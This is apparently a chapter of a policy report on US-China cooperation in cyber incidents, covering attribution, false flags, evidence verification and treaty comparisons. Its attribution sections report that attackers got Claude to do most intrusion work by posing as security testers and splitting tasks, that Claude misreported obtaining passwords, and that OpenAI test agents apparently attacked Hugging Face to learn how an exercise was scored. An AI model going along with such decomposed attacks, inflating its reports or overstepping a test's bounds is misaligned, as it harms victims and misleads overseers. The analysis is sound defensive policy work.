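In this invented case, a ransomware gang attacks a power company in Kansas on a Friday evening in January. The gang controls the attack from two rented servers in Guizhou, in south-western China, and uses an AI agent that runs on a Chinese company's hosted model. About 40,000 homes lose power. The table shows how a working channel might handle the case and where earlier arrangements would probably have failed.

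| Hours after discovery | Washington / Beijing time | What happens | Which earlier channel would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fri 18:00 / Sat 07:00 | Engineers find locked computers and commands they did not send. They switch to manual control. | None, as no message is needed yet. |
| 3 | Fri 21:00 / Sat 10:00 | The American office sends a warning and asks China to preserve the servers. | The 2024 Geneva talks set up no known office to receive it. The 2015 hotline was for requests already in difficulty. |
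| 3½ | Fri 21:30 / Sat 10:30 | The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice and asks which time zone the logs use. | The defence link: Beijing refused the call in 2023. |
| 6 | Sat 00:00 / Sat 13:00 | The hosting company copies the servers. The AI company closes the account and keeps its records. | The drug cooperation, if a dispute over Taiwan had begun that week. |
| 15 | Sat 09:00 / Sat 22:00 | China sends its first answer: a stolen card paid for the servers, and the gang's next target is a power company in Zhejiang. | The US-Russian cyber link: in 2016 the real answer took more than a week. |
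| 24 | Sat 18:00 / Sun 07:00 | American politicians blame Beijing because the servers are in China. Senior officials speak and agree that nobody has yet identified the attackers. | The 2015 ministerial dialogue, which had no meeting planned for months and stopped as the quarrel over state hacking grew. |
| 36 | Sun 06:00 / Sun 19:00 | Chinese police find the unlocking keys and, with official approval, send them. | The 2000 legal assistance agreement, which is too slow for an emergency and which Beijing suspended in 2022. |
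| 48 | Sun 18:00 / Mon 07:00 | The company is restoring its computers. Prosecutors begin a formal request for evidence. | None: the 2000 agreement suits this step if it is in force. |

The most doubtful step is getting two companies to act on a Saturday, which the Chinese duty officer has to do between the acknowledgement and hour 6. If the officer must wait until Monday for permission, the gang will have the whole weekend to wipe the servers and attack Zhejiang. Beijing has its own reason to act quickly, but it won't know that until somebody reads the AI company's records.

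If nobody in Beijing replied by 21:30 Washington time, the American office would try CNCERT and the Chinese embassy. Meanwhile, CISA would tell other American utilities which addresses to block, and the FBI would look for any of the gang's equipment outside China. The homes in Kansas could get their power back without Chinese help, because the engineers had already switched to manual control. Without the unlocking keys, though, the company might spend weeks rebuilding its computers.

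## Working out who was behind an attack

In the invented Kansas case, American politicians blamed Beijing within a day because the ransomware gang had rented two servers in Guizhou. They treated the servers' location as proof of who was responsible. Attribution means judging who carried out an act, who directed it and which tools they used. Investigators often know a lot about one of these and almost nothing about the others.

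### Four separate questions

Officials should determine separately which machines the attackers used, which people carried out the attack, whether a state directed those people, and which AI model they used.

| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Connection logs, hosting records, domain registrations | Attackers rent machines or hijack other people's |
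| Which people? | Payments, reused aliases, seized phones, informers | The name or card may belong to a victim |
| Did a state direct them? | Orders, contracts, salaries, intercepted messages | A shared interest can look like an order |
| Which AI model? | Access keys in malware, AI company records, model files on a seized server | Anyone may be able to use the model |

Investigators can find the address of an attacking machine in the victim's logs within minutes, but they may need years to prove that a state ordered the attack, and they may never be able to.

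On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 shops and food businesses in France, spoiling large amounts of food and causing at least 15 fires. Four weeks later France accused Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. France is also seeking the arrest of three men. The Paris prosecutor cited the unit's use of Persian and of internet addresses traceable to terminals in Iran, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that the unit claims its attacks under the names of supposed activist groups, such as CyberAv3ngers. Anyone who believed those claims would have mistaken a military unit for a non-state actor.

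Attackers can plant false language clues and use someone else's internet address. *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026) reports that French investigators also matched the tools and infrastructure used in the sabotage to earlier scouting of industrial equipment. That is better evidence, because a forger would have to know about the earlier activity. Iran denies involvement. The French findings do not cover a second wave of refrigeration attacks, which hit at least 11 European countries in early November. Excluding that wave was sensible, because other attackers could have copied the method from news reports.

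### Why a model's origin does not identify its user

On 12 November Bessent also said of the French attacks, "That was a Chinese model," and called Iranians using a Chinese model probably "the worst of all worlds", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* notes that he did not name the model. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, objected in Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

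The American government may have intelligence that it cannot publish. The French findings do involve a Chinese product, but UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* describes it as a scanning tool that the attackers used to find refrigeration units on the internet, rather than as an AI model.

Even if Bessent is right, the model's origin does not show who used it. Anthropic's report on the misuse of its American model, Claude, includes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The origin of an open-weight Chinese model is even weaker evidence of who used it, because people in any country can download the model.

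If the attackers used a hosted service, investigators can still use the model's origin to identify which company may have records. Bessent also complained that Chinese models lack guardrails. If he is right, that would be a reason to ask their developers for better safeguards, but it would not help show who ordered the attack on the freezers.

### How analysts state their confidence

American intelligence analysts distinguish how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. Under a 2015 directive, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. "High", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst might think a state was probably involved but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informer.

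Companies use these terms without always defining them, and China does not appear to publish a comparable scale. The two governments could avoid confusion by giving a number and a reason for each question. A notice about Kansas might give a 99% chance that the servers were in Guizhou, because the hosting company has confirmed it, and a 60% chance that a known gang was responsible, because the ransom note resembles an earlier one. On state direction, it might read "no evidence either way" rather than "50%", which a reader could mistake for the result of an investigation.

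### When a state is responsible for private hackers

Under the usual test in international law, a state is responsible for an attack by private people if they were in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of", that state when they carried it out. A criminal's attack does not meet this test merely because it suits the government. The UN's International Law Commission set out the test in 2001, in Article 8 of its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely accept this rule as customary law.

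In the leading case on how much control makes a state responsible for a group's acts, the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal used a looser test, under which "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, but the International Court of Justice reaffirmed its stricter test in 2007. Under that stricter test, a government that gave a ransomware gang money and tools would not automatically be responsible for all the gang's attacks on hospitals, though it might have broken other rules.

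France did not need Article 8 to accuse Iran, because the IRGC is part of the Iranian state. A state is responsible for its own forces even when they exceed their orders.

AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that when American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, they said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness alone would not satisfy Article 8, because a state can know about private conduct without directing it.

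A government that knows about an attack from its territory may still have a duty to stop it. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations, including one from the United States and one from China, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. They also agreed that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations should be backed by evidence. These norms are voluntary, but governments invoke them. France said the attacks on supermarket refrigerators violated international law and went against the UN framework that Iran had subscribed to, according to Yeni Şafak's *French intelligence blames Iran for supermarket refrigeration cyberattack*.

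Once Beijing had acknowledged a warning through the incident channel about servers in Guizhou, it would find it harder to claim later that it had not known about them. The same would apply to Washington if the servers were in Virginia. This makes a notice more useful to the sender, but it also gives a cautious official a reason to delay acknowledging it.

### Which clues AI weakens and strengthens

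Analysts have long used spelling mistakes, comments left in code and a programmer's habits to help identify attackers. These clues are now weaker because an attacker can ask an AI model to write clean code with comments in any language. The code may then reflect the model's style, which may also appear in code from thousands of unrelated people.

The skill shown in an attack is also much weaker evidence of a state's involvement than it was a few years ago. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that AI has removed the skill advantage that once distinguished state hackers from lone criminals. After studying the accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI agents, not by technical ability.

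An attacker's working hours used to suggest their time zone, but an AI agent can work all night. People still have to be awake to supervise it. In one sequence from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step. A victim would see a continuous attack, but the AI company could see when someone gave approval.

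Company records can therefore be better evidence than anything on the victim's machines, especially if some of them date from before the attacker began to hide. But a stolen access key can lead investigators to the wrong person, as in the dental practice example. An agent's account of its work is also unreliable. In GTG-1002, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, so an investigator who relied on its notes might count break-ins that never happened.

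Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own equipment leave no such records. In the March collection, Xiao reports the criticism that open weights make attribution much harder. AI could therefore help investigators identify careless attackers while making careful ones harder to identify.

### GTG-1002: an accusation without published evidence

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company named the group GTG-1002 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. On 13 November it announced that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

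Anthropic reported that the attackers posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available tools. Anthropic also saw signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams after collecting what they wanted.

Anthropic blamed China with "high confidence" but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Several analysts criticized the company for releasing no indicators of compromise for other security firms to check, The Express Tribune reported. The targets and the handover suggest espionage, but many countries spy on technology companies and governments. The tools are a poor clue because anyone can download them.

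A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that he was not familiar with the report but condemned "accusations made without evidence". His criticism was reasonable given the public record. Anthropic may well have stronger evidence in its account records and be withholding it to protect its methods or customers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

On the day of detection, the American government could not have known whether it was looking at spies, criminals or an unusually aggressive security test. It could have notified Beijing of a criminal gang and asked for help finding the users. But if Anthropic was right when it later concluded that China sponsored the attackers, that request would have alerted their sponsor while the company was still looking for their other accounts. If officials had instead accused Beijing that day, they would have had little evidence.

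They would have done better to warn the targets and send Beijing either nothing or only facts the attackers already knew. But if the attackers were ordinary criminals living in China, the Chinese police would have lost an early chance to catch them.

### Hugging Face: an attack with no attacker to arrest

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's incident report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably caused it.

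An official writing a notice on 16 July would have known about the intrusion but not about OpenAI's part in it. A large, coordinated attack looks like the work of a large, well-organised group, so the official might have blamed a criminal gang or a state. OpenAI would have disproved either claim four days later. If the United States had asked China to help find the gang, Chinese police would have searched for people who did not exist. If it had hinted that China was responsible, it would have had to withdraw the accusation and admit that the agents were American.

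If a notice had described the machines and methods and listed the attackers as "unknown", it would have needed only a short update to say that no human had directed the intrusion and that it had come from an American company's test. The case would then have been reclassified from misuse to malfunction.

An investigator with only the victim's logs would have found it almost impossible to infer the motive, and might reasonably have suspected theft or sabotage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the exercise's scoring worked.

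Four days was also fairly quick for a correction. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and it linked them to the attack much sooner than it disclosed the Medicare intrusion. Before either government names a suspect in an attack that AI agents seem to have carried out, it should ask its own AI companies to check whether any of their tests went wrong.

### Contractors and tolerated criminals

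Some hackers alternate between working for a government and working for themselves. Qi Haotian points out that "state and non-state domains are not insulated from one another". The United States and China have each accused the other of using private companies or criminals as cover.

In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless (Wang, 2025, *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy*). Eight of the accused worked for i-Soon, a private company, and two were police officers. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into computers at the request of China's security or police ministry, and at other times did so on its own initiative and tried to sell what it stole. They said it had dealt with at least 43 of the ministries' local bureaus. The defendants were at large when the prosecutors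 announced the charges, so no court had tested the evidence.

If the allegations are true, the break-ins that officials requested would satisfy Article 8, but those that i-Soon carried out hoping to find a buyer probably would not, even if an official later paid for the data. With so many bureaus involved, an official in Beijing might also sincerely deny an operation that a provincial office had commissioned without telling the capital.

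In a 2020 case, American prosecutors accused hackers linked to a company in Chengdu of spying on businesses and attacking them with ransomware. One hacker allegedly boasted that his closeness to the Ministry of State Security would protect him "unless something very big happens". Such protection would amount to toleration, which might breach the 2015 norm, but it would not prove that the ministry had ordered the ransomware attacks.

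China has made similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 its cybersecurity agencies said that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, using servers it had obtained through two front companies. In December 2024 they disclosed two more alleged American attacks, both on Chinese technology companies. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms that it said Chinese state hackers used. Lin replied that the NSA had attacked China's National Time Service Center and that Washington had never responded to such disclosures, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

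In an American case, the New York Times reported in 2014 that Hector Monsegur, a criminal hacker who had become an FBI informant, had coordinated attacks on hundreds of foreign websites in 2012, including some belonging to the governments of Iran, Syria, Brazil and Pakistan. The documents the newspaper cited did not show whether the FBI had ordered the attacks. Under Article 8, it would matter a great deal whether Monsegur's handlers chose the targets or only watched.

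### False flags

A group that wanted to turn the United States and China against each other could attack an American utility from servers in China, use a Chinese AI model and leave Chinese comments in the code. Lu Chuanying warns that there is no effective way to trace the outputs of AI models, and that non-state actors could exploit this to stage false-flag attacks and destroy the trust that cooperation depends on. Lu adds that these groups can take risks a state would avoid, because they do not expect retaliation in kind.

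States carried out the best-documented false flags. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged technical details that pointed to North Korean hackers. Security researchers noticed that these details did not match the rest of the code, and American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. The forgery required considerable expertise. AI could help a less skilled group imitate another's code and language, although the group would still need to know what to imitate.

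A forger usually plants evidence where the victim will find it, but has less control over the records of the hosting company, the bank and the AI company. In the utility example, American investigators would have the Chinese-language comments, while the Chinese hosting company might have records of a customer who always logged in from a third country. Neither government could easily expose the forgery with its own evidence alone, which is a strong reason to share evidence.

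A guilty government can also claim to be the victim of a false flag. American agencies say Volt Typhoon, a group that has entered the networks of American infrastructure companies, works for the Chinese state. In April 2024 a Chinese government computer emergency centre said the group was a ransomware gang called Dark Power, but the American agencies did not change their assessment. If the two governments cannot agree whether a well-known group is a state operation or a criminal one, they are unlikely to agree about a new group in its first 48 hours.

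### Why the same evidence can leave two governments apart

Two honest governments may disagree even when they have the same evidence. Take the invented attack that shut down a Californian port's cargo system. Before seeing the technical evidence, American analysts put the chance that a Chinese agency directed it at 70%. Chinese police analysts, who do not know what another ministry may have ordered, put it at 10%. Investigators then find a program that the agency's hackers have used before. Both sides agree that this discovery is five times as likely if the agency directed the attack as if it did not.

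To update a probability, first turn it into odds. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying by five gives 35 to 3, or 92%. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or 36%.

| Evidence, each item five times likelier under state direction | American estimate | Chinese estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None yet | 70% | 10% |
| One item | 92% | 36% |
| Two independent items | 98% | 74% |
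| Three independent items | 99.7% | 93% |

After one item of evidence, the American analysts are almost sure that a state directed the attack, while the Chinese analysts still think this is unlikely. Neither side has made a mistake. It takes three independent items to bring both sides above 90% confidence. A forger who could plant one of the agency's programs could probably plant three, in which case the second and third would add little.

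The analysts may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If the program has leaked and criminals often use it, investigators might be only twice as likely to find it when a state directed the attack as when none did. The American estimate would then rise to 82% and the Chinese one to 18%. The two sides would make more progress by discussing who else has used the program, which is a factual question, than by arguing about each other's starting assumptions.

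A routine denial should hardly change either estimate. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered a reporter's question about an advisory on the hacking group Salt Typhoon by saying that China opposed hacking and the spread of disinformation for political ends. Beijing gave almost the same answer about the seized domains in August 2026, and in October about Chinese AI in cyberattacks. It would probably say this whether or not it was responsible. For the same reason, an American accusation without evidence should do little to change minds in Beijing.

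### What a joint finding could cover

The two governments have already described some of the same technical facts without agreeing on who was to blame. On 28 October China's Ministry of State Security wrote that the attackers in the French refrigerator attacks had used remote management interfaces to force the equipment to defrost, according to a summary in Global Times. It advised operators to keep industrial controllers off external networks as far as possible. The FBI and CISA have also told operators to take refrigeration controllers off the internet, according to Computer Crime Research Center. The ministry published its article before France accused Iran, and its advice was just as useful without the accusation.

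A joint finding could work in the same way. For the Kansas attack, it might read:

> Both sides find that the attackers used two rented servers in Guizhou and an AI agent running on a Chinese company's hosted model. The attackers entered with a stolen password and locked the power company's computers. Both sides consider it likely that one group carried out the attack, but have not identified its members. Neither side has seen evidence that a state directed the attack. Each side will publish its own judgement of who was responsible.

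The finding is firm about the machines and the AI model, tentative about the people, and leaves each government to judge whether a state was responsible. Each statement should come with its evidence and a level of confidence, and either side should be able to ask for a correction. Each side would also need a way to check the logs the other supplied. They should agree that "neither side has seen evidence" does not clear anyone, because otherwise a government that had hired the gang could present the finding as proof of its innocence.

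Such findings would suit attacks in which neither government suspects the other. In a case like GTG-1002, Washington would not want to show Beijing its best evidence, and Beijing would not sign a document that implicated its own agencies. The two sides might still agree on which software flaws the attackers used, so that other organisations could fix them, but they would have to pursue the question of who was responsible elsewhere.

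## Checking whether the other side's information is true

Either government could send false evidence through the incident channel, or promise to act on a true warning and then do nothing. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao says that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust complicate arms control talks between the two countries. A notice about a criminal gang should be easier to check than an arms control promise, because neither side has to open its military sites.

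### Three separate checks

Take the invented Jiangsu case, in which a ransomware gang attacked a Chinese power company through two rented servers in Virginia. The two governments would want to answer three questions:

- **Authenticity:** do the logs and malware in the Chinese notice really come from the attack?
- **Completeness:** has China left out anything important?
- **Conduct:** did the Americans preserve the servers, as they said they would?

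Authenticity is the easiest to check, because the recipient has the evidence and may have matching records of its own. The recipient's conduct is harder to check because the sender can't see most police work, though a public trial or a server going offline gives some indication.

It is nearly impossible for either country to check that the other's reports are complete. If China reports no attacks on its power companies for six months, the United States can't tell from that alone whether there were none, the companies missed them, or the government is hiding them.

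Governments have wrongly taken such silence as evidence that a weapons programme did not exist, or that one did. Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. The inspectors had become suspicious partly because Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq could not document that it had destroyed its old weapons, and American officials took the gaps in its records as a sign of hidden stockpiles. Investigators found no such stockpiles after the invasion.

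A government can sometimes detect an omission by comparing the other side's account with records that the other side does not control, as the growth medium example shows. If a security company reported an attack on a Chinese hospital that Beijing had never mentioned, American officials could ask why. But this only works for attacks that somebody else noticed. An omission may also be legitimate, since officials sanitise every notice before sending it. If the sender lists the kinds of information it has withheld, as in the sample Jiangsu notice, the recipient can at least distinguish what the sender deliberately removed from what it does not have.

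### Testing logs and malware

A recipient can test whether a notice is genuine by checking the indicators of compromise in it. In the Jiangsu case, the hosting company in Virginia would look up the two server addresses and check whether the servers had contacted the power company at the times in the Chinese log. As with false flags, a forger would have little control over the hosting company's records.

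The two sides could strengthen this test by withholding part of their data. The Chinese side might send eight of the ten connection times in its log and ask the Americans to supply the other two from the hosting company's records. A correct answer would show each side that the other had genuine records.

A failed search proves little, because the hosting company may have deleted its logs. Finding the addresses in the logs does not show that the sender investigated anything, because it may have copied them from a published report. And if a government had rented the servers itself and staged the attack, the logs at both ends would still match.

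Analysts testing the malware sample would check whether it locks files and contacts the domain named in the notice. Some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is on an analyst's machine. Malware that gets new code from an AI model may behave differently each time, or do nothing once the AI company has cancelled its access key. A successful test would show what the program can do but would not prove that anyone used it in Jiangsu.

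Prompts and outputs are the hardest evidence to authenticate, because anyone can make up a convincing conversation. The AI company could add a digital signature, which would prove that the record came from the company and that nobody had changed it since. But the company is subject to the sending country's laws, so the recipient might not trust the company.

### Committing to a file before revealing it

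Sometimes a government has evidence that it cannot release yet, such as the name of "Person A" in the Ohio hospital case. It can still prove later that it had the evidence all along, by sending a cryptographic hash, the kind of code that serves as a file fingerprint:

1. The American side puts the name and supporting evidence in a file and adds a salt, which is a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the file and salt together and sends China only the hash.
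3. Once the case passes the legal test for sharing a name, it sends the file and the salt.
4. China repeats the calculation. If the result is the same, the file has not changed since the American side sent the hash.

The salt stops Chinese officials from guessing what the file says. If the file contained only a name and no salt, they could hash every name on a list of suspects and see which one matched. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256.

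The method would also be useful in disputes over attribution. Each government could send a hash of its findings before seeing the other's, so neither could change its conclusion afterwards without the other noticing. If a government hashed each item separately, it could later release server logs, for example, without releasing an intercepted phone call.

However, a hash proves only that a file has not changed, so a sender could hash a forged log as easily as a real one. A dishonest sender could also send hashes of five files, each naming a different suspect, and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the two sides could number every hash, record what it covers and agree on a date for revealing the file. If a sender missed the date without a good reason, the recipient should disregard that hash.

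### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Sun writes in the March collection that major powers generally fear sharing counterterrorism intelligence will leak sensitive data. But two governments may still want to know whether their information overlaps. Suppose each has a list of servers that it thinks a ransomware gang uses. If both found the same server independently, that entry is less likely to be mistaken or made up.

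If the two sides exchanged hashes of the addresses, the recipient could guess the entries, as with the AI companies' coded lists of banned customers. Guessing is even easier here because IPv4, the older and still common kind of internet address, has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An ordinary graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. A salt would not help, because both sides would have to know it for their hashes to match.

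Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If the United States lists servers A, B and C, and China lists C, D and E, they can find that both list C without revealing the other four. The classic version uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over an open line.

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each address into a number. The American numbers are 9, 25 and 49, and the Chinese numbers are 49, 100 and 81.
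2. Each side chooses a secret power, 3 for the United States and 7 for China. It raises its numbers to that power, divides by 107 and keeps the remainders. The United States sends 87, 3 and 56, and China sends 12, 36 and 53.
3. Each side raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power, again keeps the remainders after dividing by 107, and returns them in the same order.
4. Both sides compare the final numbers. The American list has become 19, 47 and 16, and the Chinese list 16, 4 and 40. Since 16 is on both, server C is on both lists.

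| Server | On whose list | Starting number | After the first power | After both powers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | United States | 9 | 87 | 19 |
| B | United States | 25 | 3 | 47 |
| C | Both | 49 | 56 (US), 12 (China) | **16** |
| D | China | 100 | 36 | 4 |
| E | China | 81 | 53 | 40 |

The method works because the order of the powers does not matter, so (49³)⁷ and (49⁷)³ both equal 49²¹. China cannot test guesses about servers A and B by itself, because it would need the American secret power. With a number as small as 107, China could try every power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

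Each side still learns how long the other's list is. *DP-PSI* (2022) points out that the matching entries aren't protected either. The side that receives its final numbers first could also stop before the other side gets its own.

The greatest weakness is that either side can put guesses on its list. Chinese intelligence could add the addresses of its own secret servers, and a match would reveal that the Americans had found them; American intelligence could do the same. *EsPRESSo* (2011) explains that many proofs that these protocols are secure assume the parties do not misrepresent their lists, but rival governments can hardly assume that about each other. Stronger protocols guard against a party that breaks the rules during the calculation, but they cannot stop it from substituting false entries at the start, according to *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private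 Set Intersection* (2022).

*Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a variant that reveals only the number of matches. This would help two governments decide whether a fuller exchange was worthwhile. But a party could still test for one address by submitting it among invented entries that could not match and seeing whether the count was zero or one. Limiting the number of comparisons would slow such probing. The two sides could also agree to show a log supporting each match, though this would reveal some of the information the method is meant to protect.

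*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested a related method on a week of connection logs from 54 Canadian institutions. The method searched for outside IP addresses that had contacted at least three institutions within the same hour, which is a sign of a coordinated attack. The average hourly comparison involved 33 institutions, with about 144,000 addresses on the longest list, and took 170 seconds. The slowest took 438 seconds.

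This is good evidence that the method is fast enough, even for lists much longer than two governments would probably compare, but weak evidence that rivals could use it safely. The institutions belonged to a joint security programme and already sent it their logs in readable form, so they had little reason to cheat. No government appears to have published a trial with a rival.

### Asking a third party

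A neutral panel could examine evidence that neither government wanted to show the other. In the Kansas case, Swiss and Singaporean engineers could receive the American power company's logs and copies of the servers in Guizhou, and report only whether the two matched. A panel could also stop some of the probing in private set intersection by checking that each entry came from a genuine investigation. Both governments would have to trust the panel's members not to leak anything, and the panel could examine only what the governments gave it.

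No international body appears to have a standing mandate to investigate cyberattacks. The best comparison is probably the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors and a network of approved laboratories. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. It did not say who had used it, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

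In 2016 a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW also blamed a non-state actor when it concluded that Islamic State had used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea the year before. The same team blamed the Syrian government for other chemical attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017.

A US-China panel would be more likely to survive if the two governments created it themselves and asked it only technical questions, such as whether a malware sample does what the government that shared it claims. It should not need approval from the UN Security Council, where either country could veto an investigation. The panel would still take days or weeks to reach a conclusion, so it could help settle a dispute after an attack but would be too slow to help a government decide whether to act on an urgent warning.

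### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors or formal verification system. One reason is that a small laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use, and destroy the culture before inspectors arrive. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the convention.

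Political disagreement has been as much of an obstacle. Governments began negotiating a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching determined cheaters.

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to a UN (2026) record of its February session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August, members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft report's text. That figure overstates how close they are to agreement, because the group works by consensus and members may withdraw their consent to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails.

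Verification was among the last disputes. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and members disagreed about what a proposed new group on verification should discuss. On the last day of the August session, they reached a compromise on most of the wording. The compromise only covers topics for further discussion, so even if the report passes, it will not allow inspectors to visit laboratories.

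The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two countries that had raised objections at recent sessions. The United States and China also disagreed in August over a sentence mentioning the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary set of principles for responsible science. American diplomats wanted to delete the sentence, although Chinese and American universities had helped write the guidelines together. The two governments are unlikely to agree soon on inspecting each other's laboratories if they cannot agree to mention a voluntary code.

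Suppose American officials suspect a private laboratory in Suzhou of making a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention requires China to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons, so the Chinese police would be responsible for searching the laboratory. The United States could complain to the Security Council, but China could veto an investigation. In 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but the Suzhou laboratory would be suspected only of making a pathogen.

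China could still make its answer more believable by letting scientists from a third country accompany the police and seal duplicate samples for testing in China and elsewhere. If moving the samples was too dangerous, the scientists could test them in China and report only whether the samples contained a pathogen on an agreed list. The scientists could not rule out that the owner had destroyed or moved a culture before the search.

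A government may struggle to establish the facts even on its own territory. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory run by a Chinese citizen. Some containers were labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens. A congressional committee later complained that federal health officials had declined to test the samples. If China had asked what was in them, the United States could not have given a complete answer.

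Michael O'Hanlon, in his reply to Chan, considers "societal verification" of leading scientists' work promising. The term usually means relying on colleagues and other members of the public to report suspicious activity. The Reedley case supports this approach, since no treaty inspector or AI company found that laboratory. But colleagues are less likely to notice someone who works alone, and a scientist who reports a suspicion to a foreign government may risk prison.

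### Observing what the recipient did

The sender of a notice can observe some of what happens next. None of these observations is conclusive:

| What the recipient says | What the sender can observe | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "We seized the server" | It stops responding | The gang switched it off |
| "The company closed the AI account" | The access key found in the malware stops working | The rightful owner cancelled the key |
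| "We preserved the records" | A hash of the copied disk arrives within hours | The copy may be incomplete |
| "We arrested the suspect" | A public charge or trial | The case may concern a different crime |

The hash of the copied disk would be particularly useful. If the Americans sent it on the day of the Jiangsu notice, the Chinese side could use it, once they received the copy, to detect any changes made after that day.

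An arrest can leave a government's intentions unclear. When Russia arrested ransomware suspects in January 2022, the United States could see the arrests but not whether Russia ever intended to punish anyone for attacking American companies. Russia's security service announced that it had detained 14 members of the REvil gang at Washington's request, and published a video. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russian prosecutors then tried several of the suspects over stolen payment cards, and in 2025 a court convicted four and released them because they had already served their time.

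The sender should also check whether the attacks stop. If they do, the notice may have worked, or the gang may have changed its methods. If the attacks continue from the same servers a week after the recipient promised to seize them, the recipient has probably broken its promise or been unable to keep it.

### Keeping a score

Each government could keep count of how many of the other's notices it had confirmed, refuted or been unable to settle. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, already lets users record "sightings" of a particular indicator, according to the MISP Project. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) proposes a way to score what users share there.

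The score should be separate for each kind of notice. This table uses invented numbers for notices from one country:

| Kind of notice | Confirmed | Refuted | Unanswered | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ransomware | 27 | 3 | 10 | 88% |
| Infrastructure sabotage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Biological plot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

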